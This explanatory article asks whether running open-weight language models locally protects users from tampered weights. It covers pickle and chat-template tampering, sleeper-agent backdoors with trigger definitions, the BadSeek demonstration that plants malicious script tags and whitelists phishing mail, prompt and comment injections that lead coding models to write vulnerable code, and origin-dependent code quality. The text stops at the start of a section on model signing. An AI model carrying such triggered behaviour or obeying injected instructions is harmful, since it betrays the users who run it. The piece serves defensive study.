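# Does running an AI model locally protect you if its weights may be compromised?

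## What a downloaded model contains and where it can be tampered with

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model outputs. Running a model locally means running it on hardware the user controls, such as a laptop, a desktop with a good graphics card, or a company server. The user's prompts then don't have to go to the company that trained the model, which is the main reason many people run models locally. But the user has also downloaded several gigabytes of numbers that no one can read the way a programmer reads source code. Strangers have often repackaged these files, and sometimes the files come with programs attached. Whether running a model locally protects the user depends on what the files contain and who has handled them.

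People do it anyway for several reasons. The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, lists data privacy, security, auditability and control over implementation, and attributes a good part of the growth to cost. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest hub for sharing models, adds that governments can run open-weight models on domestic hardware and rely less on foreign-controlled clouds.

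Chinese developers supply the largest share of the models these people download, 41% over the past year by Hugging Face's count in March 2026. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and led by more than 400 million cumulative downloads by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for much of the Chinese total. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported in August that Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta over the year. Meta and Nvidia have since released new open models. The download figures are not evidence of tampering. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, rejects national origin as a risk category, arguing that many different parties can plant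 a backdoor and that each file should be judged on its own lineage and behaviour.

### From the training run to the laptop

A developer trains a model's weights, perhaps eight billion of them, on a very large body of text, most of it from the public web. The result is the base model. The developer's staff control the data, the training and the tests, so they can put anything they like into it. Outsiders can also try to tamper with it by planting documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them, an attack described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on detecting backdoors. Users can rarely check for either kind of tampering. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available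 training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

Next, somebody else adapts the base model. They may fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset, or train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the base model's behaviour. Whoever chooses the dataset decides what the model learns from it, and may do harm by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues include the case of an innocent user whose training set happens to contain poisoned examples. Fine-tunes of fine-tunes are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that model cards, the pages that describe each model, get shorter and rely more on templates and automatic text in later generations, when more people may have changed the weights.

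Merging involves no training. In its simplest form a person takes two models of the same shape and averages them number by number:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_B$$

where θ stands for the full set of weights and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each parent contributes. A home computer is enough for this, and *Model Merging* (2026) reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard. That figure exaggerates their reach, though. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of heavily downloaded models, merges drew only 1.3% of downloads in 2025. Still, a person who merges two models need not know what either parent learned.

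Our model's eight billion weights, at the usual 16 bits each, take up 16 gigabytes. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. This is the version that matters for most home users, and often the developer did not make it. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, third among the sources of derivative models, behind Qwen and Google. None of these sources reports any misuse by such groups, but these groups are still in a powerful position. Rounding changes nearly every stored number, so the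 user cannot simply compare the file with the original. An attacker can also craft weights whose bad behaviour appears only after rounding.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an attacker could interfere when a model is uploaded to a hub or downloaded from it. The attacker can copy a harmless model, alter it and publish it as an improved version. They can hijack a trusted publisher's account. They can also change the files in transit, on a mirror or in the cache where the user's machine keeps its copy. The paper is about the code that accompanies a model, but an attacker could swap a weight file by the same routes. Changes to the cache are particularly relevant to running a model locally, because an altered copy on the disk still works when the machine is offline.

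On the laptop, a runtime such as llama.cpp or Ollama loads the weights and produces text. Its maintainers, and anyone who distributes a tampered build, control every step from loading the file to displaying the text. Many users now add an agent harness, which is software that lets a model use tools. Matsuoka describes the harness as preparing the model's input, keeping its memory, carrying out its tool calls, supplying passwords and keys, and applying any approval rules. People who write plugins or tool descriptions can alter the harness, and so can a poisoned document stored in the agent's memory. Matsuoka uses the agent program OpenClaw as an example, without singling it out as unsafe. Its documentation describes a shell tool that can create, edit or delete files wherever the host permits, with sandboxing off by default. Matsuoka argues that the same weights can produce odd text in a chat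 window and destroy files under a permissive harness.

### What arrives in the download

The weights make up nearly all of a downloaded model's size. The download also includes a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces the model processes, and a configuration, which records settings such as the number of layers and the maximum input length. It usually includes a chat template too, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, marking who spoke and where each turn ends. According to NobodyWho, the developers of a local runtime, the template is a script in a templating language called Jinja2 and also formats tool descriptions, tool calls and their results. An altered template can therefore insert text that the user never typed, even if the weights are unchanged.

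Some models also ship Python code, because a researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to distribute the code that defines it or leave every user to rebuild it by hand. The loading library runs that code once the user switches on a setting to trust it, and the code can then do anything that other Python programs started by the user can do. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%, and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope, another hub. These shares probably understate how many people encounter the problem, since a widely downloaded model can count as a single repository. One example Siddiq and colleagues give is DeepSeek-R1, which Longpre and colleagues rank as the most downloaded of the models created in the year to August 2025.

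Whether a weight file can run code depends on its format. Pickle is the old default format of PyTorch, the framework most developers use to train models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out in order, and that these instructions can import and call functions, including ones that execute arbitrary code. Opening the file may therefore be enough to run an attacker's program. Hugging Face scans pickles uploaded to its hub for suspicious imports but warns that the scan is not foolproof. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) still described pickle as a pervasive security problem.

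Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove that danger. A safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes, written in JSON (a plain text notation), followed by the raw numbers. It contains nothing to execute, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading it cannot run arbitrary code. This guarantee covers only loading the file, not any Python files in the same folder or what the numbers make the model do. Safetensors had become the hub's default format by April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

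Most people who run a model on a laptop will encounter the GGUF format, because llama.cpp and related programs use it and because its quantized types make large models feasible on local devices, as Hugging Face's *GGUF* notes. A single GGUF file holds a list of named settings followed by the weights. The settings include the tokenizer and the chat template, so a user who downloads the file also gets whatever template its maker included. The specification, in the copy that Debian distributes, requires only a few technical fields. It recommends others for the name of the person who quantized the model and for the parent models, but these are free text that the file's maker can fill in or leave blank. Under the specification, the weights should also be close or identical to the original, and the maker should record any deviation, but nothing in the format enforces this.

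### Three threats

Microsoft, in announcing Bullwinkel and colleagues' work, divides a model into weights and code and observes that an attacker can tamper with both. Code tampering is ordinary malware, which malware scanners are built to catch. Tampering with weights is a different business, since the attacker adds no program and the model has simply learned something unwanted. For a person choosing a download it helps to split the weights case again, according to who did it:

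- **Backdoored weights.** The base model carries hidden behaviour in the very form its developer released. The developer may have put it there, or an insider, or someone who poisoned the training data from outside.
- **Poisoned fine-tunes.** The base model was clean, and somebody downstream added the behaviour through a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or another reworking of the weights.
- **Tampered files or tools.** The harm lies in software around the weights, such as a pickle file that runs code, a loading script, an altered chat template, a doctored runtime or a malicious plugin.

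The split matters because a check that works on one of these can be useless on another. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, and a user can compare the hash of a download with the one the developer published. A match rules out a swap along the way, but it doesn't detect a backdoor in the developer's own weights. The base model's developer has no matching hash for a poisoned fine-tune, because a fine-tuned file is supposed to differ from the base. Matsuoka adds that quite different mechanisms can leave the same trace, such as a tool call that sends a file away, and that an investigator needs different evidence to tell them apart.

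### What a backdoor is

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until its trigger appears, as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the input text, y is the output text, and θ is again the weights. The left side is the probability that the model produces y when given x. If the input does not contain the trigger T, the outputs follow the baseline distribution, marked b, which is the model's ordinary behaviour. If it does, they follow the target distribution, marked t, which is the behaviour the attacker trained in. In one of the paper's test cases, the trigger is a short marker built around the word "deployment", and the trained response is a fixed hostile sentence, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

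The same θ appears on both lines. The file contains no separate malicious component or "if" statement for a scanner to find, because training has spread the condition through the same weights that the model uses for ordinary tasks. A tester whose prompts never contain T samples only from the baseline, however many prompts they try.

Under this definition, the target behaviour need not be harmful. Microsoft mentions triggers that people insert to fingerprint a model, and these have the same form. Real backdoors can also respond to part of a trigger, although the formula treats the trigger as either present or absent. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models fragments of the trigger, and in the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the behaviour about half the time.

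The trigger can also be something other than a phrase. Matsuoka writes the condition as T(x, e, m, h) = 1, where e is the environment (a retrieved web page, a tool description), m is the agent's stored memory and h is the state of the harness. The output can be an action as well as text. Under this definition, the trigger could be a date, the presence of a particular tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. The condition can also sit outside the weights, in memory or in the harness, and then even a clean model will act on it. Testing a model in a chat window therefore doesn't test how it behaves in the harness where it will work.

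### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which concerns who can see the data, from integrity, which here concerns whether the user can trust what the model writes and does. Running a model locally directly helps with confidentiality. A hosted provider receives the user's prompts in normal operation and, as Matsuoka remarks, needs no backdoor to keep them. A model on a machine with no network path cannot send data out on its own, even if its weights encode malicious behavior.

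Running a model locally does not improve its integrity, because moving θ from a data centre to a laptop changes none of its numbers. A model that writes insecure code when its trigger appears will write the same code on the laptop. Much of the disagreement over local running arises because people who say it protects users are mostly thinking of who sees the data, while people who say it leaves the main risk in place are mostly thinking of what the model might do. Advocates of checking a model's origin also care about integrity, but such a check concerns whether anyone has altered the file since a known party approved it, which is a weaker property than the integrity of the model's behaviour. A failure of integrity can also expose data, since a backdoored local model can leak private files if its harness gives it access to them and to an email account.

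## The case that running locally protects users

Weights are numbers, and numbers cannot open a network connection. Vendors and consultants make this argument most bluntly. According to kimchi.dev, a vendor's blog with a commercial interest in the answer, "a matrix of numbers has no networking capability," and any traffic comes from the serving software around the model, which the user or the host chooses and can audit. The lab that trained the model has no connection to it after the download. Trust Insights, a consultancy, compares a model to a CSV file, a plain table of figures that can't spy on anyone.

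That is right about the numbers, though not about pickle files. Matsuoka confines the claim to a local model with no network, which has no autonomous means to "phone home", and treats a leak as something that needs five conditions at once:

$$\text{leak} \;\Rightarrow\; S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

A leak requires five things: access to a secret (S), a trigger that has fired (T), the authority to propose or take an action (A), an open path out (E), and an adversary who can receive or decode the result (R). If any one is missing, the leak fails. Going offline removes E, whatever the attacker trained into the weights and however well the trigger is designed. The best thing about this view is that the protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the model, so the user doesn't have to find a backdoor or even know whether there is one.

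A local model on a connected machine offers less protection, and whether E holds then depends on the runtime and any tools the model can use. Matsuoka says a self-hosted chat model normally has no external destination of its own, but gives the highest risk rating to a self-hosted agent that has both access to secrets and an uncontrolled way to send data out. Users should also check that the model is running on their own machine. Ollama has a cloud mode, and the Chinese-language news digest anoni.net (2026) warns in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* that choosing it moves the processing off the user's machine.

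People who hold this view also distinguish between who trained a model and who receives the prompts. The University of Notre Dame's *DeepSeek Explained* bases campus rules on that distinction. The university does not approve DeepSeek's own API, the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model. It permits chat with DeepSeek through American companies, but only with public data, and it lists running the downloaded models locally among its safe options. Olejnik describes the benefit of running locally in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*: "Your data never leaves your device."

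### Records that someone else keeps

A court can force a hosted service to keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025 the judge in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The blogger Simon Willison pointed out that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), deleted chats would normally have been erased within 30 days. The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or businesses using Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI stores no prompts or answers. People with ordinary accounts had no way to make OpenAI erase a conversation while the order stood. The obligation ended on September 26, 2025, though OpenAI wrote the following month that it would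 keep storing some data dating from April to September.

The plaintiffs then asked to read the logs. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objects that the Times first wanted 1.4 billion conversations and now wanted 20 million, most of them from people with no connection to the case. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million, and in January 2026 a district judge upheld the order, partly because users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The court also relied on two safeguards, a requirement that OpenAI strip out identifying details and a protective order governing what the other side may do with the logs. But the 20 million conversations came from tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. In March 2026 the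 magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs generated before it introduced a copyright filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Courts can also release one person's chats. In December 2026 a California judge made public the ChatGPT conversations of the person who carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The judge refused OpenAI's request for confidentiality and lifted most of the redactions (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). That case is extreme, but there are more ordinary ones. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that chat histories had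 figured in 12 legal cases by September. In a privacy suit in August, OpenAI argued that users consent to terms under which it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

When a model runs locally, a legal demand for a conversation has to go to the user, who will usually know about it and can contest it. If the user's program saves a history, a litigant can still demand it and the police can seize the laptop, but the user can choose to save nothing. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, makes the underlying point in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would collect less to begin with and keep data only as long as it needed it.

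### Breaches, mostly at the middlemen

The most detailed evidence on prompt theft comes from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake login keys, so any later use of either showed that someone had read that prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three breached providers. None of them knew of the breach until Dragos told them, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026).

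At one provider, attackers copied every test request that arrived during a few short windows in late October, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. In Matsuoka's terms, the theft required no trigger and no model with authority to act, so clean weights would not have prevented it. Some of the stolen prompts carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which can't stop an intruder from copying prompts even if the host honors it.

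A Chinese lab that Dragos does not name fetched links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no collection or no retention. Its scraper also visited links from prompts the researchers sent to American hosts reselling the lab's models. This counts against kimchi.dev's slogan that a model's origin is not the data's destination, and against Notre Dame's confidence in American-hosted copies. The slogan still holds when the model runs on the user's own offline machine.

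MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has since said that its security monitoring extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and automatically opened some of the links, according to anoni.net's summary. Apart from those visits, MiniMax found no sign in the requests it examined that prompts or responses had reached third parties. It has switched off the mechanism on the routes it identified.

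Other exposures needed less skill. Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes questions on to models such as ChatGPT and Claude, left its database open. A researcher told 404 Media that the database gave access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users (*Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*). An open storage bucket at the AI service 302.ai exposed over 144,000 chat logs, though Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports no confirmed malicious access. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a breach at the hosting company Fireworks that affected users of the note-taking service Notion, many of whom had presumably never heard of Fireworks. The breach was limited to fewer than 1% of workspaces, and most records contained nothing to identify the user, according to AiSeek's *Notion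 AI conversation records may have been viewed by a third party* (2026).

Nearly all of these failures happened at hosts, resellers and wrapper apps rather than at the large labs, so a user could avoid many of them without buying hardware by going straight to the company that runs the model. According to anoni.net, Dragos considers this the least exposed hosted option, though a data-sharing agreement or a breach at that company could still expose the prompts. A court could also still obtain the company's logs.

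### A copy that stays the same

A host can change the model it runs at any time, and customers who only send and receive text have no file to hash. Dragos found a marketplace seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, and a router that sent some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator says it has stopped. Neither case involved swapped weights, so they are weaker evidence for silent changes to a model than the breaches are for leaks. Still, a thousand hidden tokens can change a model's answers considerably, and customers had no practical way of noticing them. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes to make these findings.

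A model file on the user's disk stays the same until somebody changes it. The user can record its hash at the start and check months later that the file is identical. They can also read the chat template, scan the accompanying code, move everything to a machine with no network card, and rerun old prompts to compare the results with earlier ones. Having a local copy also matters after an incident, because Matsuoka's recovery scheme involves replacing suspect weights with a known-good, pinned copy (one fixed version), which a hosted customer doesn't have.

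None of this shows that the file was good on the first day.

### The same weights on someone else's machine

Users of local and hosted models both trust weights no one can read, so this criticism of running locally applies to hosting too. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, describes OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to other companies' servers, as offering more than 600 models through more than 80 hosts. Its models include DeepSeek and Qwen, families that people also download. Since a backdoor works the same on a host's server as on a laptop, running the model locally adds no backdoor risk, and it removes exposure to the host's logs, staff and intruders. Users of closed hosted models are arguably worse off, because outsiders have no weights to examine. Some services narrow the gap by using attestation to prove what they are running, but proving that a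 host runs a particular file doesn't reveal much about what the model learned.

This argument seems correct, but it compares only the weights and leaves out what a host can do about them. After the Dragos findings, OpenRouter dropped three providers, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the access points for particular models) and notified the customers who might be affected. Nobody can do the same for downloaded files. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, a hub could take down its page, but every downloaded copy would still work, and many owners would never find out.

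A host's power to withdraw a model from everyone at once is a real advantage, but how much it helps depends on whether the host would notice a backdoor, and that ability is unproven. OpenRouter acted because outsiders had alerted it, and the problem was data handling, not bad weights. The automated monitoring that OpenAI was planning in November 2025 looks for users who misuse a model, for example to threaten someone's life or carry out cyberattacks, rather than for a model that misleads its users. Monitoring also requires the provider's software to examine conversations, which is part of what local users want to avoid. However, a large host sees far more outputs than any single user and could spot a pattern that no individual would.

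The comparison also assumes that the laptop and the host run the same weights, but often they don't, because many home users run other people's quantized builds. Matsuoka puts third-party derivatives in a separate category, whose main risks are unknown training history and possibly unsafe packaging. A company with data-centre hardware has less reason to download a stranger's 4-bit file, though an anonymous marketplace seller might run anything. People who run models locally therefore tend to choose riskier files, even though running a model locally does not itself introduce a backdoor.

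The user can close most of that gap by downloading the developer's own release, or by quantizing it at home. Larger models make this expensive. Olejnik suggests a powerful machine with at least 64 gigabytes of memory. According to anoni.net, the cheapest complete machine among Dragos's examples costs $6,950. Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting suits only the most sensitive work. People with modest laptops therefore rely most on the repackagers.

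Trust Insights concludes that models are always safe inside a company's own walls, but these arguments don't support a claim that broad. Its narrower claim, that a local model is as private and secure as the rest of the firm's computers, is easier to defend. Having no network path and a fixed copy of the model doesn't affect whether its answers are correct. Even for a local chat model with no tools, Matsuoka lists manipulated text and disclosures that the user carries out by hand among the remaining harms.

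## The case that running locally leaves the main risk in place

People who think the main risk remains mostly accept that running a model locally keeps prompts private, but they say it doesn't change who shaped the model. Nobody can tell from reading the weights what the model will do. The user still runs its code or believes its answers, and on a private machine nobody else is watching the output.

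Few people dispute that weights are unreadable. When the security writer Bruce Schneier posted *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025), which linked to the blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), a reader objected to calling such models open source because weights are closer to machine code than to source code. Weights are even harder to read than machine code. Programmers have decompilers that turn machine code back into something they can follow, but *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that no decompiler exists for weights.

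### BadSeek

The post appeared in February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Some people wanted R1 banned, and a common reply was that it posed little risk because anyone could download it and run it offline. The post's author built a model called BadSeek to counter this argument. According to the post, self-hosting mostly removes the risk of a host keeping the user's data, but not the risks in the model's files.

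BadSeek is a version of Alibaba's small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with only its first layer changed. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. BadSeek's first layer produces roughly the output that the original layer would have produced if the system prompt (the standing instructions an application gives a model) had also contained an order to plant a backdoor. The remaining layers are unchanged, and the model follows the order as it would any other. Because the order never appears in the real prompt, a user who logs every word sent to the model will find only harmless text.

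When a user asks BadSeek to write a web page, it adds a malicious script tag, which makes a visitor's browser run a program. When used as a phishing filter, it rates any email from the model author's domain as safe, even if the email is malicious. The model needs no network connection to do either. The harm comes later, when the user publishes the page online or trusts the email.

One way to check for tampering is to subtract the original weights from the altered ones. The author plotted this difference for a backdoored model, and the plot shows that numbers changed but gives no clue to the purpose. A distributor could explain the difference as a small improvement or as rounding from quantization. The check also needs a clean original, so there would have been nothing to compare if Alibaba had put the behaviour in before release.

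Reviewing the generated code is a better defence, but the post gives two reasons not to rely on it. Developers often run code on their own machines before anyone reviews it, and a subtler backdoor could be a single wrong letter in the name of a software package. Asking BadSeek for its instructions exposes the planted one, but the author expects that further training could easily prevent this.

BadSeek is a demonstration, not a measured study. The post gives no success rates or scores on standard coding tests, and it describes no trial with reviewers who didn't know what to look for. Its claim that the model otherwise behaves like the original therefore rests on examples. The author also didn't try to pass the file off as clean, and Hugging Face's *Backdoored Model* page labels it openly. BadSeek does show that one person, cheaply and without Alibaba's help, could make a file that works as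 a normal coding model and harms people who run it on their own hardware.

### Clean models that are easy to mislead

An attacker may not need to tamper with the weights. In *The security paradox of local LLMs*, written for the software company Quesma, Migdal (2025) tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model that fits on a good home computer. One attack requested an ordinary web server with a hidden surprise feature, which turned out to let outsiders run code on the server. With the best wording, the model wrote the vulnerable code in 95 of 100 attempts. Other wordings succeeded in 86% of 800 attempts, a fairer figure because choosing the best prompt after the fact overstates the success rate. Another attack used quick-fire questions as a distraction before requesting a script that would fetch and run a remote program, and it worked 43.5% of the time.

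This weakness is not a backdoor. Nothing in the test suggests that anyone had tampered with gpt-oss-20b, and the model wrote insecure code because the prompt called for it. A backdoored model can harm a user whose own input is clean. To exploit gpt-oss-20b, an attacker needs the developer to feed it text the attacker has written, perhaps in a project's documentation, a forum thread or a plugin's output. Keeping strangers' text away from the model would therefore stop Migdal's attacks, while replacing it with a freshly verified copy would change nothing. Filtering out such text would not help with BadSeek, because its instruction is already in the weights.

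Migdal attributes the weakness to small models' poorer reasoning and more limited safety training, and adds that providers often monitor prompts to hosted models for malicious intent. The evidence that hosted models do better is limited. Migdal only spot-checked GPT-5, then a leading hosted model, which resisted the first prompt but was vulnerable to the distraction attack at a lower, unstated rate. Like a backdoor, the weakness would remain if the same model ran on a rented server, so local users are more exposed mainly because their hardware limits them to smaller models.

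*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, October 2026) reports a larger test, in which ten open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion weights completed 700 half-written web functions, each containing a comment that called for something insecure. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 ordinary coding tasks. The gap overstates the comments' effect, because every attack task put user input somewhere risky, while most of the ordinary tasks offered few chances to write insecure code. The comments also stated the insecure aim explicitly, which a careful attacker might not do. But the result doesn't depend on one detector, since the rate on the attack tasks was still about 62% to 79% for eight models and 46% to 54% for the other two without the detector that matched known patterns.

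Choosing a bigger or more heavily tuned model within this group brought no clear benefit. One of IBM's Granite 4.0 models, which IBM signs cryptographically, had the highest rate of all. A signature can show that IBM released a file, but it doesn't make the model less likely to act on a stranger's comment.

*NameTrap* (2026) used variable names to elicit vulnerable code, and tested whole coding agents instead of bare models. Six agents, all using the same 4-bit build of Qwen-3.5-27B, produced the vulnerable code in 22.5% to 56.0% of attempts. Aider had the highest rate, and the other five agents stayed at or below 30.8%. Since the weights were the same, much of the difference came from the harness.

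A local user can do some of the monitoring that a host might do. Migdal recommends running generated code in a sandbox first, scanning it for dangerous patterns and checking it with a small second model. When Munir and colleagues tested the last two methods, Bandit, a common scanner for Python code, caught 21% of the vulnerable completions and a small judge model caught 71%. All three of their screens together still missed more than a fifth. The premise that nobody else is watching is true of most laptops, but a hosted user's provider may not be checking the code either.

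### Country of origin as a stand-in for trust

If nobody can read the weights, one fallback is to judge a model by who made it, and US officials increasingly judge by the developer's country. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that a company adopting a model also brings in the influence of those who trained it. On this reasoning, running the model locally is no defence, because the influence comes with the file. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the Cursor coding tool), which used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

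The committee compares these models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison is imperfect because a telecom supplier can keep sending updates to its equipment, while a model's developer can't update a file on someone else's disk, so any hidden behaviour must be in the weights when the user downloads them. However, a model that has been built into other products is much harder to find and remove than a router.

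Policy already reflects this concern. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and third-party products developed with them. European Union agencies have instead been evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, according to Ofonagoro's *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

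Some data supports the security case. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes a 2026 test of four Chinese coding models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the system prompt mentioned a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's stayed flat, and Claude's did not increase. The trials used both cloud services and locally hosted copies, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

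In *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, also recommends banning the Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. Its test offers limited support for a ban. The models refused so many requests that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. The only American model in the comparison was a closed one from a leading lab, so the test can't separate the effect of nationality from that of general quality. Booz Allen found ordinary exploitable flaws, and it states that the models "did not generate backdoors".

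A narrower experiment, reported in Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, used a copy of Qwen3-Coder that the testers ran themselves. They had it build the same small web service repeatedly, changing only the named customer, and then attacked each running app. Apps for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Luria concludes that self-hosting does not help, because "the weakness travels inside the code the model writes." Luria's company, Hirundo, sells a method for removing such behaviour, so it has an interest in the result.

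Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps Qwen3-Coder generated for a US defense company and 59% of those it generated for a Chinese contractor, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. With 190 apps per customer, chance could shift that 11-point gap by about ten points either way. The 59% is arguably more useful to someone choosing a coding model, since most of the apps were hackable even when the customer was the Chinese contractor.

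It is also unclear whether the difference is a backdoor that someone planted. The gap disappeared when Hirundo altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment, which is decent evidence that the cause lies in the weights. But political training could have produced the gap unintentionally. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports that small random changes to a prompt, such as typos, can lead coding models to write vulnerable code, and Qwen3-Coder-30B is among the models it studied.

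*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no systematic link between the user's persona and security flaws in code written by two American models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5. But its personas described demographic groups, so the result is only loosely comparable to tests that name governments and defense contractors.

Tests of how easily models can be misled give mixed support for judging a model's risk by its country of origin. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The agency's AI testing centre, CAISI, later judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, potentially more robust to such hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study of attempts to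 talk open-weight models out of their safety rules, found that America's Llama 3.3 and China's Qwen 3 were both more susceptible over long conversations than Google's Gemma 3. Cisco attributes the differences to each lab's priorities. None of these tests looked for backdoors.

Matsuoka objects to judging a model by its origin because anyone who modifies it after release could also have planted a backdoor. BadSeek's base model, Qwen, came from China, but a blogger who had no part in making Qwen added the backdoor, so checking Qwen's nationality would have revealed nothing about the attacker. The House committee itself warns that people can adapt and rename a model without disclosing where it came from. Luria reports that Cursor, an American company, built its coding model on the Chinese model Kimi, which a buyer who checked only the company's address would miss.

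Matsuoka's objection is strongest for files that have passed through many hands, as much of what people run on laptops has, and weaker for files that come straight from the developer. Matsuoka grants that the original developer has unusually broad power to plant a backdoor. It is therefore reasonable to ask which government can pressure that developer, particularly if the user is a defense contractor that a foreign state has reason to target. For a hobbyist with a repackaged 4-bit file, who repackaged it probably matters more.

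Hirundo has published a "Westernized" Qwen3-Coder on Hugging Face as a fix for Chinese influence, but users cannot read its altered weights either. Anyone who downloads it has to trust Hirundo as well as Alibaba.

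## The case for checking models the way signed software is checked

People run plenty of software they can't inspect. Hardly anyone could read the machine code in a phone update, but the phone checks that the update came from the phone's manufacturer, and the owner trusts the manufacturer. Advocates of model signing want the same arrangement for models. A user who can't read Alibaba's or Hirundo's weights can still decide which companies to trust, and then needs proof only that the file on the disk is the one the company released.

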